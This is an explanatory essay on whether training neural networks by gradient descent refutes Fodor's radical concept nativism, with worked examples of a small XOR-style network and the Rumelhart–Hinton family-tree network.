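# Does training a neural network by gradient descent count as learning concepts in the nativist's sense?

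## Fodor's argument and what gradient descent does

Concept nativism is the view that people have some concepts that they did not learn. Almost everyone is a nativist to some degree, because a learner has to start with something, and the dispute is over how much. Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), an American philosopher of mind, took the most extreme position in the modern debate. He argued that nearly all the concepts people express with single words are unlearned, including CARBURETOR as well as RED (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals). This position is usually called radical concept nativism, though Fodor also called it "mad-dog" nativism.

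In this debate, a concept is a mental representation that can be part of a complete thought, the way DOG is part of the thought that dogs bark. Some concepts contain other concepts, as PURPLE ACCORDION contains PURPLE and ACCORDION. Primitive concepts contain no others, and Fodor's case began with these.

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. A trained network seems to contain representations that the untrained one lacked. Perhaps, then, training is a way of learning new concepts and Fodor was wrong. Or perhaps training isn't learning in the sense he meant, or it merely picks out something that was available from the start. Choosing among these answers requires an exact statement of Fodor's argument and an account of what training does to a network.

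### The hypothesis-testing argument

*No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism* (Japola-DesVergnes, 2013) gives an example of the kind of experiment Fodor had in mind. An experimenter shows a subject cards with colored shapes, and the subject has to work out which cards show a "flurg". The experimenter says no when the subject guesses that a yellow square is a flurg, and yes for a green circle. After enough cards, the subject correctly concludes that a flurg is anything green or triangular. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s under the name "concept learning".

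Fodor objected that the subject framed every guess, including the correct one, with concepts they already had. The steps below roughly follow Cain's (2013) reconstruction of the argument in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*.

1. Learning a concept C means framing and confirming a hypothesis of the form "something is C if and only if it is F". For the cards, the hypothesis is "something is a flurg if and only if it is green or triangular".
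2. To frame that hypothesis, the learner must already be able to represent F. The subject must be able to represent being green or triangular.
3. If C is complex, the learner can represent F with concepts more basic than C. The subject has GREEN, OR and TRIANGULAR, and puts them together.
4. If C is primitive, no more basic concepts will do the job, and the learner can represent F only by using C. To learn GREEN, the subject would need GREEN.
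5. So nobody can learn a primitive concept.
6. Most concepts that people express with single words are primitive.
7. So most such concepts are unlearned.

For step 4, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *LOT 2* quotes Fodor's wording of the hypothesis that a learner of GREEN would have to confirm: "It's the green things that GREEN applies to". Anyone who can test that hypothesis already knows what GREEN means. The review also quotes a comparison from the nineteenth-century debate about abstraction, to a person who looks for his spectacles through the spectacles on his nose.

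In the symposium transcript *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Cognitive Science Society, 2005), Fodor said that empiricists since Locke had accepted this reasoning as obvious. According to Fodor, Hume assumed that people learn their complex concepts and are born with the simple ones. Step 6 was new, and it extended the conclusion from a few sensory ideas to nearly the whole vocabulary.

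The psychologist Steven Pinker, by Cain's account, rejects step 6 because he thinks most word meanings do break down into more basic concepts. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reject step 1, and in earlier work they rejected step 4. Step 1 matters most for neural networks. Fodor defended it on the grounds that "the inductive theory of learning is the only one we've got" (quoted in the blog post *Fodor on Concepts*, 2013). Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, record the reply that people and animals learn plenty without testing hypotheses, as when they develop food aversions, get used to noises or improve at free throws. Gradient descent is at least a concrete process, whereas the philosophers who made this reply, as Rule and Piantadosi point out, gave no concrete proposal for how a concept could come about in the same way.

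### How the argument changed

Fodor restated the argument several times over more than thirty years, and the versions rule out different things. A network might therefore be a counterexample to one version and consistent with another.

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that thinking takes place in an internal system of symbols, and that learning cannot increase that system's expressive power, meaning the range of things it can represent. In its strict form, given in *Fodor on Concepts and Language* (Amini, 2023), the claim is that nobody can learn a language whose predicates pick out sets of things that no predicate of the learner's existing system could pick out. The argument is that a new concept is either a combination of old ones, which the existing system could already express, or a new primitive, for which the learner has no way to frame a hypothesis.

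Rule and Piantadosi illustrate the first half with a model of word learning whose built-in concepts include CAUSE, GO and UP. The model can assemble LIFT from these, since x lifts y when x causes y to go up. LIFT is convenient, but it adds nothing to what CAUSE, GO and UP could already express together. They compare this to programming in Python, where no program, however long, lets Python express something it previously could not. Fodor left it unclear in 1975 whether assembling LIFT counts as learning a concept. He said that it did, more or less, and then put "concept learning" in ironic quotation marks.

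Step 6 became central in *The present status of the innateness controversy* (1981). Fodor's evidence was that attempts to define words had mostly failed. BACHELOR may well be UNMARRIED MAN, but hardly any other ordinary word has a definition that survives scrutiny, even though philosophers and linguists had long been looking for them. *Fodor on Concepts* recounts that he and Jerrold Katz once tried to analyze word meanings into trees of simpler features, and the tree for "cat" ended in a feature called CAT. Fodor inferred from such failures that DOG, HOUSE, PROTON and the rest have no conceptual parts, so steps 1 to 5 apply to all of them. Cain notes in *50,000 Innate Concepts?* that a typical speaker's vocabulary alone would then require some 50,000 unlearned concepts, and a large dictionary ten times as many. Fodor wrote at the end of the 1981 paper, "I am not convinced myself."

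That paper also gave a clearer answer about complex concepts. A combination such as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR might at first exist only as a candidate inside the learning mechanism, unavailable to memory, perception and general reasoning. Once the evidence confirms the candidate, the rest of the mind can use it. Fodor was willing to call that learning, which was a small concession because he counted so few concepts as complex.

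The 1981 argument has a gap that bears directly on networks. Failure to find a definition for DOG is evidence that DOG has no other *concepts* as parts. Rule and Piantadosi argue that it may still have parts of another kind, pieces of computation that are too small or too odd to be constituents of thoughts. If so, a concept can have structure without having a definition, and the evidence that DOG has no definition doesn't establish the lack of structure that step 6 requires.

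By the time of *LOT 2: The Language of Thought Revisited* (2008), Fodor had decided that he didn't need step 6. To test whether flurgs are the green or triangular things, the flurg subject has to think of things as green or triangular, and anyone who can do that already has the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. The subject therefore had the complex concept before confirming anything, so step 3 no longer offers a way out. Fodor concluded that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused", and this conclusion covers every concept, primitive or complex.

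This last version depends on Fodor's thesis that being able to think about a property is enough for having the concept of it. At the 2005 symposium, he complained that most psychologists instead equated having a concept with a skill, typically sorting things that fall under it from things that don't. He thought they had it backward, because people sort the Cs from the rest by thinking about which things are C. Many neural networks sort inputs, but for Fodor, perfectly sorting cards that are green or triangular from the rest would not by itself show that a system has the concept green or triangular.

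Margolis and Laurence seem to have a clean counterexample to the 2008 version. A dancer who missed a class is trying to learn Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight figures in sequence. She watches the others, forms a partial representation of the sequence, and corrects her mistakes until only one gap remains. When she sees what belongs there, she represents the whole dance for the first time, already confident that the representation is right. All of the confirming took place before she had the complete concept, so she didn't need the concept to do it. Fodor claimed that his argument was *a priori*, so one such case is enough to refute it for complex concepts. The case doesn't show that primitive concepts can be learned, though, because the dancer already had a concept for every figure before she arrived. Margolis and Laurence accordingly treat primitive concepts as a separate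 problem. The part of Fodor's argument that deals with them, steps 1 to 5, has stayed constant through all three versions.

### Learning, acquisition and triggering

Fodor came to think that none of this implies that people are born with all their concepts. He separated acquisition from learning. Acquisition is any way of coming to have a concept. Learning is acquisition by a rational process, in which experience confirms something about the concept's content. If someone learns COW from cows, encounters with cows must serve as evidence that COW applies to cows. Fodor contrasted learning with acquiring a concept through surgery, a pill, or a blow to the head. Rule and Piantadosi add the case of a person who acquires SATURN on first seeing a swan. The resulting concept might be perfectly good, but the swan was no evidence for anything about Saturn, and only neurology could explain the change.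 A process that produces a concept without evidence supporting its content is called brute-causal.

Fodor's earlier writings explained concept acquisition mostly by triggering, a brute-causal process. The organism's biology provides for a concept in advance, and a suitable stimulus makes it available, much as a moving object sets off imprinting in a newly hatched gosling. On this view, people acquire the concept RED by seeing something red.

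Fodor's own statements count against Japola-DesVergnes's claim that his 2008 book commits him to the innateness of all concepts. He told the 2005 symposium that a concept can be neither innate nor learned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the 2008 book explicitly distinguishes "innate" from "unlearned". In that book he also sketched a way for brains to acquire concepts without learning them. Her criticism of triggering is still a good one. Fodor assumed that a stimulus can trigger only a concept that is already in place, and he gave no reason why an innate *mechanism* for forming concepts wouldn't do just as well.

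Fodor himself saw a further difficulty with triggers, which he called the doorknob/DOORKNOB problem. A trigger can in principle be anything, yet people get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs and never from giraffes. This match is expected if experience works as evidence, because doorknobs are the best evidence about doorknobs, but it needs some other explanation if experience works as a trigger. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, concluded that most concepts come about in neither way. He agreed with Fodor that people do not acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but he denied that the experience behind them is arbitrary or that it merely switches on a ready-made device. He held that the mind first does a good deal of processing on that experience. Whether such an intermediate process counts as learning is close to the question that gradient descent raises.

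Out of all this come two conditions that a process has to meet before Fodor would count it as learning a concept:

- The concept must be new to the learner. A process that only changes the learner's opinion about a concept already in hand is what Fodor called belief fixation.
- Experience must support the concept's content through a rational process, so that the change makes sense given what the learner's representations mean. Philosophers call an account of this sort an explanation by content.

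Fodor claims that no process is both rational and able to produce a new concept. Hypothesis testing is rational, but it requires the learner to already have the concept. A blow to the head might produce an entirely new concept, but it isn't a rational process. A counterexample would have to be a single process that meets both conditions.

The first condition is hard to apply because "new" means different things in different versions of Fodor's argument. When the subject combines GREEN, OR and TRIANGULAR, the result isn't new by the 1975 standard, because it adds no expressive power. By the 1981 standard it can still be new, because the rest of the mind couldn't use it before. By the 2008 standard it isn't new, because the subject had to be able to think it in order to test it. Arguments about whether training produces new representations often depend on which standard the speaker has in mind.

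### What happens when a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function, made of many simple units, that turns input numbers into output numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, adds another adjustable number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. People often say "weights" to mean both weights and biases, and the symbol θ stands for the full list. The architecture is the number of units, how they connect in layers, and which operations they perform, none of which change during training. The initialization is the set of values θ has before training, which are usually random.

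To train the network, engineers need examples with known right answers and a loss, written L(θ), which is a number that measures how badly the network does on those examples with its present weights. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry is a slope: it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one weight went up slightly while the others stayed put. Gradient descent then applies one rule over and over:

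θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Gradient descent replaces each weight with its old value minus η times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, where η is a small number called the learning rate. This lowers a weight if raising it would increase the loss, and raises it if that would reduce the loss. Rule and Piantadosi regard each possible setting of the weights as a hypothesis. Step 1 would then apply to training, but the update formula doesn't require that description.

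A network small enough to work through by hand makes this less abstract. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. To keep the cards in view, let x1 be 1 when the figure is green and x2 be 1 when it is triangular. The job is to output 1 when exactly one input is on, so a green circle counts, a red triangle counts, and a green triangle doesn't. Between the inputs and the output y sit two "hidden" units, h1 and h2:

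h1 = σ(a1x1 + a2x2 + a3)

h2 = σ(b1x1 + b2x2 + b3)

y = σ(c1h1 + c2h2 + c3)

The curve σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and equals one half at z = 0. There are nine parameters in all.

The network needs its hidden units. Suppose the output came straight from the inputs, as σ(c1x1 + c2x2 + c3), and an output above one half meant "yes". The right answers would require c3 < 0 (neither input on), c1 + c3 > 0 and c2 + c3 > 0 (one on), and c1 + c2 + c3 < 0 (both on). Adding the middle two gives c1 + c2 + 2c3 > 0, so c1 + c2 + c3 is greater than −c3, which is positive, and this contradicts the last requirement. No training could get such a network to do the job, so any network that does it has to compute something between the inputs and the output.

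This example works through one update, starting from the arbitrary weights in the table below. The input is a green circle, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the right answer is 1. The first hidden unit outputs σ(0.5) = 0.622 and the second outputs σ(−0.5) = 0.378. The network's output is y = σ(0.160) = 0.540, so it is close to undecided. A common loss for this kind of task is −ln y when the right answer is 1 and −ln(1 − y) when it is 0, so the loss here is 0.616.

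To get the slopes, work backward from the output. With this loss, the error at the output is simply y minus the right answer, or −0.460. The slope for each c is that error times whatever the weight multiplies, which is h1 for c1, h2 for c2, and 1 for the bias c3. The error then passes back to each hidden unit, multiplied by the weight that connects the unit to the output and by the steepness of the unit's own curve, h(1 − h), which is 0.235 for both. That gives −0.460 × 0.5 × 0.235 = −0.054 for h1 and −0.460 × (−0.4) × 0.235 = 0.043 for h2. Multiplying by the inputs yields the remaining slopes. This backward pass goes by the name of backpropagation, and it is the chain rule of calculus with careful bookkeeping. With η = 1, the step looks like this:

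| Parameter | Start | Slope | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.400 | −0.054 | 0.454 |
| a2 | −0.200 | 0 | −0.200 |
| a3 | 0.100 | −0.054 | 0.154 |
| b1 | −0.300 | 0.043 | −0.343 |
| b2 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| b3 | −0.200 | 0.043 | −0.243 |
| c1 | 0.500 | −0.286 | 0.786 |
| c2 | −0.400 | −0.174 | −0.226 |
| c3 | 0 | −0.460 | 0.460 |

The weights on x2 don't change, because x2 was off and didn't contribute to the error. On the green circle the output rises from 0.540 to 0.709 and the loss falls to 0.345. But the same step also raises the output for a green triangle, from 0.519 to 0.694, when the right answer is 0. A step on that example would lower it again. Training usually averages the slopes over several examples, or takes the examples in turn, and repeats until the weights settle at values that work for all of them.

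Here is one set of weights that does, with round numbers for legibility:

h1 = σ(20x1 + 20x2 − 10)

h2 = σ(20x1 + 20x2 − 30)

output = σ(20h1 − 20h2 − 10)

| x1 (green) | x2 (triangular) | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00000 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00000 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The first hidden unit comes on when at least one input is on, so it responds to cards whose figures are green or triangular, which are the flurgs. The second comes on only when both inputs are on, and the output comes on when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. Actual training runs end with less tidy numbers. They may swap the two units' roles or divide the task differently, with one unit for green but not triangular and the other for triangular but not green. From some starting points, they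 get stuck before reaching a solution.

At the arbitrary starting weights, no cut-off on h1 could have separated flurgs from the rest, because its value with both inputs off (0.525) lay between its values for a triangle that wasn't green (0.475) and a green figure that wasn't a triangle (0.622). The update rule contains nine slopes and no term for "green or triangular". However, whoever set up the task supplied green and triangular as ready-made inputs, so h1 is at best a complex concept built from given parts. Large networks that take in raw pixels or fragments of text are the more interesting case, because nobody supplies GREEN as an input.

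Nobody can work out what such a network does by reading its weights either, as one can when there are only nine, so researchers use a few ideas and tools to describe what has formed inside it. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in a layer's activity (a weighted combination of its units), responds to. In the finished network above, h1's feature is "at least one input is on".

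A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's internal activity. It can succeed even before the network is trained. At the arbitrary starting weights, h1 + h2 exceeds 0.99 exactly when at least one input is on, though by a thin margin.

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that re-expresses the activity of a layer in another network using features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it by gradient descent to reconstruct that activity with only a few features active for any given input.

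## The view that training only selects among options fixed in advance

After training, the hidden unit h1 in the nine-parameter network responds to cards that are green or triangular, which it didn't do at the start. A nativist can accept this and still deny that training produced anything new. Training moved the network from one possible setting of its weights to another, and the set of possible settings never changed.

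Rule and Piantadosi make this argument on Fodor's behalf, although they reject his conclusion. They begin with statistical learners that assign a probability to each hypothesis in a set and adjust the probabilities as data come in, so no amount of data can give such a learner a hypothesis from outside the set. They then apply the argument to neural networks by treating each point in an architecture's weight space, the set of all weight settings it allows, as a hypothesis. Training changes which setting the network has, but the architecture fixes the possible settings in advance. In Fodor's terms, this would make training a case of belief fixation.

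### Counting the options

Suppose a computer stores each of the nine parameters in 8 bits, so each can take 256 values, say the whole numbers from −128 to 127. The nine parameters then have 256^9 = 2^72 possible settings, or about 4.7 × 10^21. The tidy solution with its 20s, −10s and −30 was already one of them before anybody showed the network a card.

There are far fewer input-output functions than settings. Two binary inputs can occur in four combinations, and a yes or no for each combination gives 2^4 = 16 possible functions. This architecture can compute all 16, so on average 2^68 settings share each one. For example, flipping the sign of every weight and bias feeding h1 in the tidy solution makes h1 come on for cards that are neither green nor triangular. Changing c1 from 20 to −20 and c3 from −10 to 10 then restores the network's original output on every card. The two versions compute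 the same function, but one has a unit that responds to flurgs and the other has a unit that responds to everything else. A nativist who says that the options were fixed therefore needs to say whether the options are settings, functions or features.

With more inputs, the architecture becomes a serious restriction. A network with ten binary inputs and two hidden units has 25 parameters, so at 8 bits each it has 2^200 settings and can compute at most 2^200 functions. But there are 2^1024 yes-or-no functions of ten binary inputs. The architecture excludes nearly all of them before training begins, and no amount of data can change that. Both sides can accept this part of the nativist's case.

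This version of nativism also avoids an objection that Hilary Putnam made to Fodor. As Rule and Piantadosi report, Putnam argued that evolution couldn't have supplied people with a concept like PERCEPTRON, because it would have had to anticipate every future culture and environment. Fixing a weight space doesn't require that foresight. An engineer who chooses two inputs and two hidden units fixes all 2^72 settings, including those that pick out flurgs, without thinking about flurgs.

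### Fixed rules and changing rules

Turing (1950) raised a similar puzzle in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that a learning machine may seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. Such rules never change, so it isn't obvious what learning could change. Turing agreed that these rules are fixed, but answered that learning changes other, less pretentious rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while ordinary laws change. In a neural network, the permanent rules are the architecture and the update formula, and the ephemeral ones are the weights.

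In the same paper, Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. We can use this comparison to test the nativist's use of "there from the start". A strip of paper with nine spaces, each for one of 256 characters, also has 2^72 possible inscriptions, and one of them is "doorknobs". That inscription is possible before anyone writes on the strip, but it would be strange to conclude that the blank strip already has "doorknobs" on it.

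Still, a nativist can accept Turing's answer. He showed that a machine with permanent rules can change its behavior, but this leaves open whether the change creates something new or only realizes a possibility that was already there. Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends much of Fodor's position, thinks it only realizes an existing possibility.

Rey's *Innate and Learned* (2014) responds to *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), in which the developmental psychologist Susan Carey argued that children come to have number concepts they previously had no means of expressing. His response depends on a distinction between possessing a concept and manifesting it. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey (2014) explains that Rey calls a concept manifest if it is available now for thought, inference and action, and possessed if it has the potential to become manifest. Rey grants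 that learning can make more concepts manifest, which increases what he calls functioning psychological expressive power but not semantic expressive power, the range of what the mind could express at all. He concludes that it is reasonable to regard concepts as both innate and often learned.

On this reading, the untrained nine-parameter network possesses all 16 functions and manifests one. If an output above one half counts as yes, the network at its arbitrary starting weights outputs yes for every card except a triangle that isn't green, though by very thin margins. Training then makes a different function manifest. Rey's view therefore allows that training is learning but denies that what the network learns is new to it. Fodor went further and denied that even the process of making a concept manifest could be learning. Rule and Piantadosi point out that this makes Rey's reading of Fodor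 awkward, because it is hard to see why Fodor would have insisted on that denial if possession meant only potential.

### What "there beforehand" can mean

An option can be there before training in at least three senses, and the nativist's argument looks much stronger when they run together:

- A theorist who knows the architecture can define a set that contains the option.
- The system itself represents the option, so that it can test it or compare it with others.
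- Some course of training would bring the system from its actual starting state to the option.

Every point in weight space is there in the sense that a theorist can define it, but the learner may have nothing that corresponds to that definition. Carey (2011) gives a similar example in *Precis of the origin of concepts*. A chemist can define gold as the element with atomic number 79, but infants plainly don't start with the concepts ELEMENT and ATOMIC NUMBER. Definability also fails to distinguish one human concept from another if, as Rule and Piantadosi argue, people can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. In that case, every concept that is a computation was definable in terms of each person's initial resources, and nobody's expressive power could ever increase, through learning or otherwise.

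Fodor's circularity argument applies only if the option is already represented, because his objection is that a learner must already use the concept to frame the hypothesis. The argument doesn't apply if the learner has only the *potential* to use the concept. Even the candidates that Fodor confined to the learning mechanism in 1981 count as represented in this sense, because the mechanism could check them against evidence.

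Some computer models of learning do represent their options. Carey describes one by Piantadosi and colleagues (2012) that learns to count. It starts with 15 primitives, including concepts for sets of one, two, three and four things, and builds candidate rules from them in a logical notation. It scores each candidate by how simple it is and how well it fits examples of number words paired with sets. After more than 11,000 candidates, it arrives at a rule that gives the right word for sets of up to ten. Fodor's description fits this learner very well, because the rule was written out in full in the model before the model confirmed it.

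The nine-parameter network contains no list of candidates. It stores one setting at a time, which takes nine bytes, while a list of all the possible settings would take about 4 × 10^22 bytes. The slopes that guide each update don't include a description of the setting where training will end.

The size of the list doesn't settle whether training only selects among fixed options. Rule and Piantadosi note that many models with explicit hypotheses draw them one at a time and never represent the whole space. A nativist could say gradient descent does the same, with the current weights as the hypothesis under test. Each update would then produce a new hypothesis for the next card to test, so the network would always have a hypothesis before confirming it.

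That seems right, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis was in the network before *training*. The update that put it there depended on errors the network had made on earlier cards. Rule and Piantadosi report a related argument by the philosopher Deigan (2022) about models that draw hypotheses at random. Such a model may have no reliable way to call up a particular hypothesis until it happens to draw and label it, and Deigan concludes that the model couldn't represent the hypothesis until then. His argument depends on the randomness, so it doesn't apply directly to gradient descent, which follows a fixed path once the starting weights and the order of examples are set. It does show that a system can generate an option without having represented it first.

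A fixed architecture might also imply a fixed set of represented options if the primitive symbols were part of the architecture. In a classical language of thought they are, much as basic operations are built into a programming language. Weiskopf (2007), in *The Origins of Concepts*, lists two major objections to his own account of concept learning, one of which is that no cognitive mechanism can change the mind's basic architecture. That premise is true of standard neural networks, because gradient descent changes only the weights. But it doesn't follow that their primitives are fixed. The architecture of the nine-parameter network includes two hidden units, but the weights determine whether either of them responds to flurgs, to green triangles, or to nothing in particular.

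An option can be in the weight space even if training can't reach it. Suppose the two hidden units in the same network start with the same incoming weights and biases and the same weight to the output. On any card, both units then produce the same number, receive the same share of the error, and have the same slopes. Every update therefore changes them in the same way, and they stay identical however long training lasts. Two identical units can do no more than one, so the output can only depend on whether a single weighted sum of x1 and x2 is above or below some cut-off, and no such cut-off solves the card task. Vast numbers of settings in the weight space do solve it, but gradient descent can't reach any of them from this start.

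Engineers avoid the problem by starting with random weights, but the example shows that a weight space can contain options that a given network could never learn, so it is a poor measure of that network's potential. The set of options that training can reach would be a better one. A nativist who used that measure would have an interesting claim about the limits of learning, but would lose Fodor's argument, because the fact that training could produce a feature is no reason to think that the network needed it in order to be trained.

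### Is the view empty?

Carey's main complaint is that Rey's notion of possession is "unproblematic, but empty". Any concept that people use must have had the potential to result from some process of development, so by Rey's definition even the most extreme opponent of nativism would have to agree that SEVEN, QUARK and DEMOCRACY are innately possessed. Innate possession in this sense therefore can't be what Fodor and his critics have been arguing about for decades.

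Her stronger objection to the nativist is that learning, if it is hypothesis testing as Fodor held, can choose only among manifest concepts. A concept that is possessed but not manifest can't appear in a hypothesis, so Rey can't support his view with Fodor's argument that learners must have a concept to test it.

Carey illustrates the difference between possible and represented outcomes with the indigo bunting, a songbird that migrates at night and steers by the stars. Natural selection could hardly have built in a picture of the North Star, because different stars hold that position over many thousands of years. Instead, a nestling watches the sky turn, finds the center of rotation, and stores the pattern of stars around it. When Emlen raised nestlings in a planetarium where the sky turned around a different point, they later steered by that point. A scientist can study the very large range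 of star patterns the mechanism could have stored, but the nestling represented none of them before it watched the sky, including the one around Polaris. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that the bird may have had a NORTH STAR concept all along and only learned where the star was. Even then, it didn't learn this by choosing among star patterns it already represented.

The charge of emptiness is slightly too strong, because a claim about everything a system could ever express does rule some things out. The network with ten inputs can't compute most functions of those inputs, and Rule and Piantadosi observe that the bunting's star-learning mechanism would probably never yield CARBURETOR, whatever information it received. Carey treats the limits of a learning mechanism as a proper subject for research. She concedes that a full description of infants' innate logical resources might show that those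 resources are enough to express arithmetic. If it did, she would stop claiming that learning to count increases expressive power, but she would still deny that children get their number concepts by logical construction.

The step from "the system could come to express this" to "the system already has this concept" still adds nothing of substance. Rule and Piantadosi apply a test from the philosopher David Chalmers: ban the disputed words and see whether any disagreement remains. Without "innate" and "possess", Rey and Carey could give the same account of the nine-parameter network, which is that the architecture allowed the solution, the starting weights didn't compute it, and training on the cards led to weights that did.

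Rey's best reply is that data alone can't determine how a learner generalizes. In the abstract of a 2012 talk, *Learning, Expressive Power and Mad Dog Nativism*, he called this the main argument for Fodor's view and credited versions of it to Wittgenstein, Goodman, Chomsky and Kripke. Goodman's version uses an invented word, "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect the next one to be green. The evidence doesn't favor "green", so the preference must come from the learner. Rey infers that learners select among hypotheses they can already express, since otherwise they could never settle on one of the infinitely many that fit the data.

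The card task can show the same thing. Suppose an experimenter trains the network on every kind of card except green triangles. The right answer is no for a card with neither property and yes for a card with only one. Two of the 16 functions, "green or triangular" and "green or triangular but not both", fit these cards perfectly. The training cards alone therefore can't explain how the network later classifies a green triangle. The rest of the explanation has to come from the architecture, the starting weights and the update rule, which were all in place before training began.

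Rey is right that something prior to experience has to make the difference. But it follows that the learner can already express the hypotheses only if learning is a choice among hypotheses. A network might end up with "green or triangular" because that function needs only one hidden unit and the other needs two, so gradient descent tends to find it sooner. This would be a built-in bias toward that function, and it could exist even if no unit in the untrained network responded to the function. Carey makes the corresponding point about children and animals. "Accounting for the constraints on induction is everybody's problem", she writes, and she thinks the way to solve it is to find out how each learning mechanism works. To show that a built-in bias is a built-in concept, a nativist would need experiments on untrained networks showing that they already represent something with the right content.

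## The view that training creates new primitive representations

Some of Fodor's opponents think that neural networks refute him. For example, nothing in a network represents being a vowel until training produces such a representation in its hidden layers. If this new representation has no older ones as parts, it is primitive, and the network got it from examples. One small network like this would prove Fodor wrong, provided its training is rational enough to count as learning.

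### The family-tree network

The classic demonstration is in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), the paper that made backpropagation famous. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people in three generations. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The network had to complete triples of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as "Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer". There are twelve relationships and 104 true triples.

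The input layer has one unit for each of 24 people and one for each of 12 relationships. To ask for Colin's aunts, the experimenters switched on only the units for Colin and has-aunt. The people units feed six hidden units, and the relationship units feed six others. Those twelve feed a central layer of twelve, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. Colin has two aunts, so two output units should come on. Training consisted of 1,500 passes through 100 of the triples.

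Hinton (1986) points out in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that this coding makes all pairs of people equally similar, because any two people's input patterns differ in exactly two of the 24 places, whether or not the people are related.

Rumelhart and colleagues examined the trained weights from the people units to their six hidden units. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians, unit 2 encoded a person's generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart produced similar patterns. The network also completed the four triples held out of training. This was a small test, but a network that had only memorized the other 100 triples would have had no basis for the answers.

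Only one person unit is on at a time, so the activity of hidden unit 2 for Colin depends only on the weight from Colin's input unit and the bias. Unit 2 is therefore equivalent to a list of 24 numbers, one per person. It encodes generation in the sense that people of the same generation have similar numbers. The numbers started out small and random, and training produced this pattern.

No input unit represents a person's generation, no triple mentions it, and the error depended only on which people the output units indicated. But the triples contain the pattern, because parents are always one generation above their children, and husbands and wives in these trees always belong to the same generation. Hinton describes such features as "only implicit" in what the network is shown. This fits the view of Fodor's opponents, who want the new representation to come from experience.

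Hinton also offers a description that a nativist might prefer. To avoid the question of what a unit means, he suggests listing the people who switch it on. Each unit then divides the people into two sets, and finding good representations becomes a search among possible divisions. Twenty-four people have 2^24 = 16,777,216 subsets, and a hidden unit could respond to any of them because each person has a separate weight. A division by generation was therefore possible from the start, but nothing in the untrained network represented it.

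Training changed the units, but what they represent is less certain. No triple includes anyone's nationality. The network's only evidence was that people in one tree are never related to people in the other, so "belongs to the first tree" describes unit 1 just as well as "is English" does. The researchers took the nationalities from the names they had given people.

### Concepts as regions

The philosopher Paul Churchland based a general theory of concepts, known as state-space semantics, on networks like this one. The theory represents each pattern of activity in a hidden layer as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A concept, according to the theory, is a region of this space, with typical examples near the middle and doubtful ones toward the edge. Training shapes the space until inputs that need the same treatment fall in the same region.

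The nine-parameter network has two hidden units, so its space is a square. The table gives the position of each kind of card at the arbitrary starting weights and in the tidy solution.

| Card | h1, h2 at the start | h1, h2 in the tidy solution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither green nor triangular | 0.525, 0.450 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Green only | 0.622, 0.378 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Triangular only | 0.475, 0.599 | 1.00, 0.00 |
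| Both | 0.574, 0.525 | 1.00, 1.00 |

The two kinds of card that need a "yes" start 0.266 apart, farther than any other pair, but occupy the same point in the solution. The region around that point corresponds to "green or triangular but not both", a feature that neither hidden unit responds to alone.

The region is new, but it might not be primitive. A card falls in it when h1 is on and h2 is off, which looks like a combination of two features, "at least one" and "not both". According to Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Fodor and his colleagues read Churchland this way. They took each hidden unit to represent a small feature, and a pattern across the units to represent a weighted conjunction of those features. On that reading, Churchland's concepts would be complex. Shea replies that in many networks a single hidden unit doesn't represent anything,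 so there are no smaller representations for the pattern to combine. The tidy solution is a poor guide to those networks, because both of its hidden units happen to match features that are easy to name.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore also asked how two networks with different axes could share a concept, a problem that matters most for separately trained networks.

### Weak and strong change

In *Associative Engines* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark tried to say what networks can do that Fodor's learners can't by distinguishing weak from strong representational change. Stich's review of the book, *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), identifies weak change with the kind of learning Fodor described, in which a learner only recombines the concepts it starts with. In strong change, training alters the basic elements. Clark's clearest cases are networks that start from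 random weights. He thought it pointless to treat those weights as a stock of representations.

In *Minimal Rationalism*, Clark calls such a network an "existence proof" that something very close to rational concept learning can happen without ready-made symbols. Unlike the effects of a blow to the head, what the network acquires depends on the specific content of its training examples, and the network doesn't acquire it by combining existing representations. Yet Clark accepts as "surely true" that a system's representational *potential* can't increase. Strong change therefore alters which representations a network actually has, which is compatible with Rey's claim that the range of possible representations never grows.

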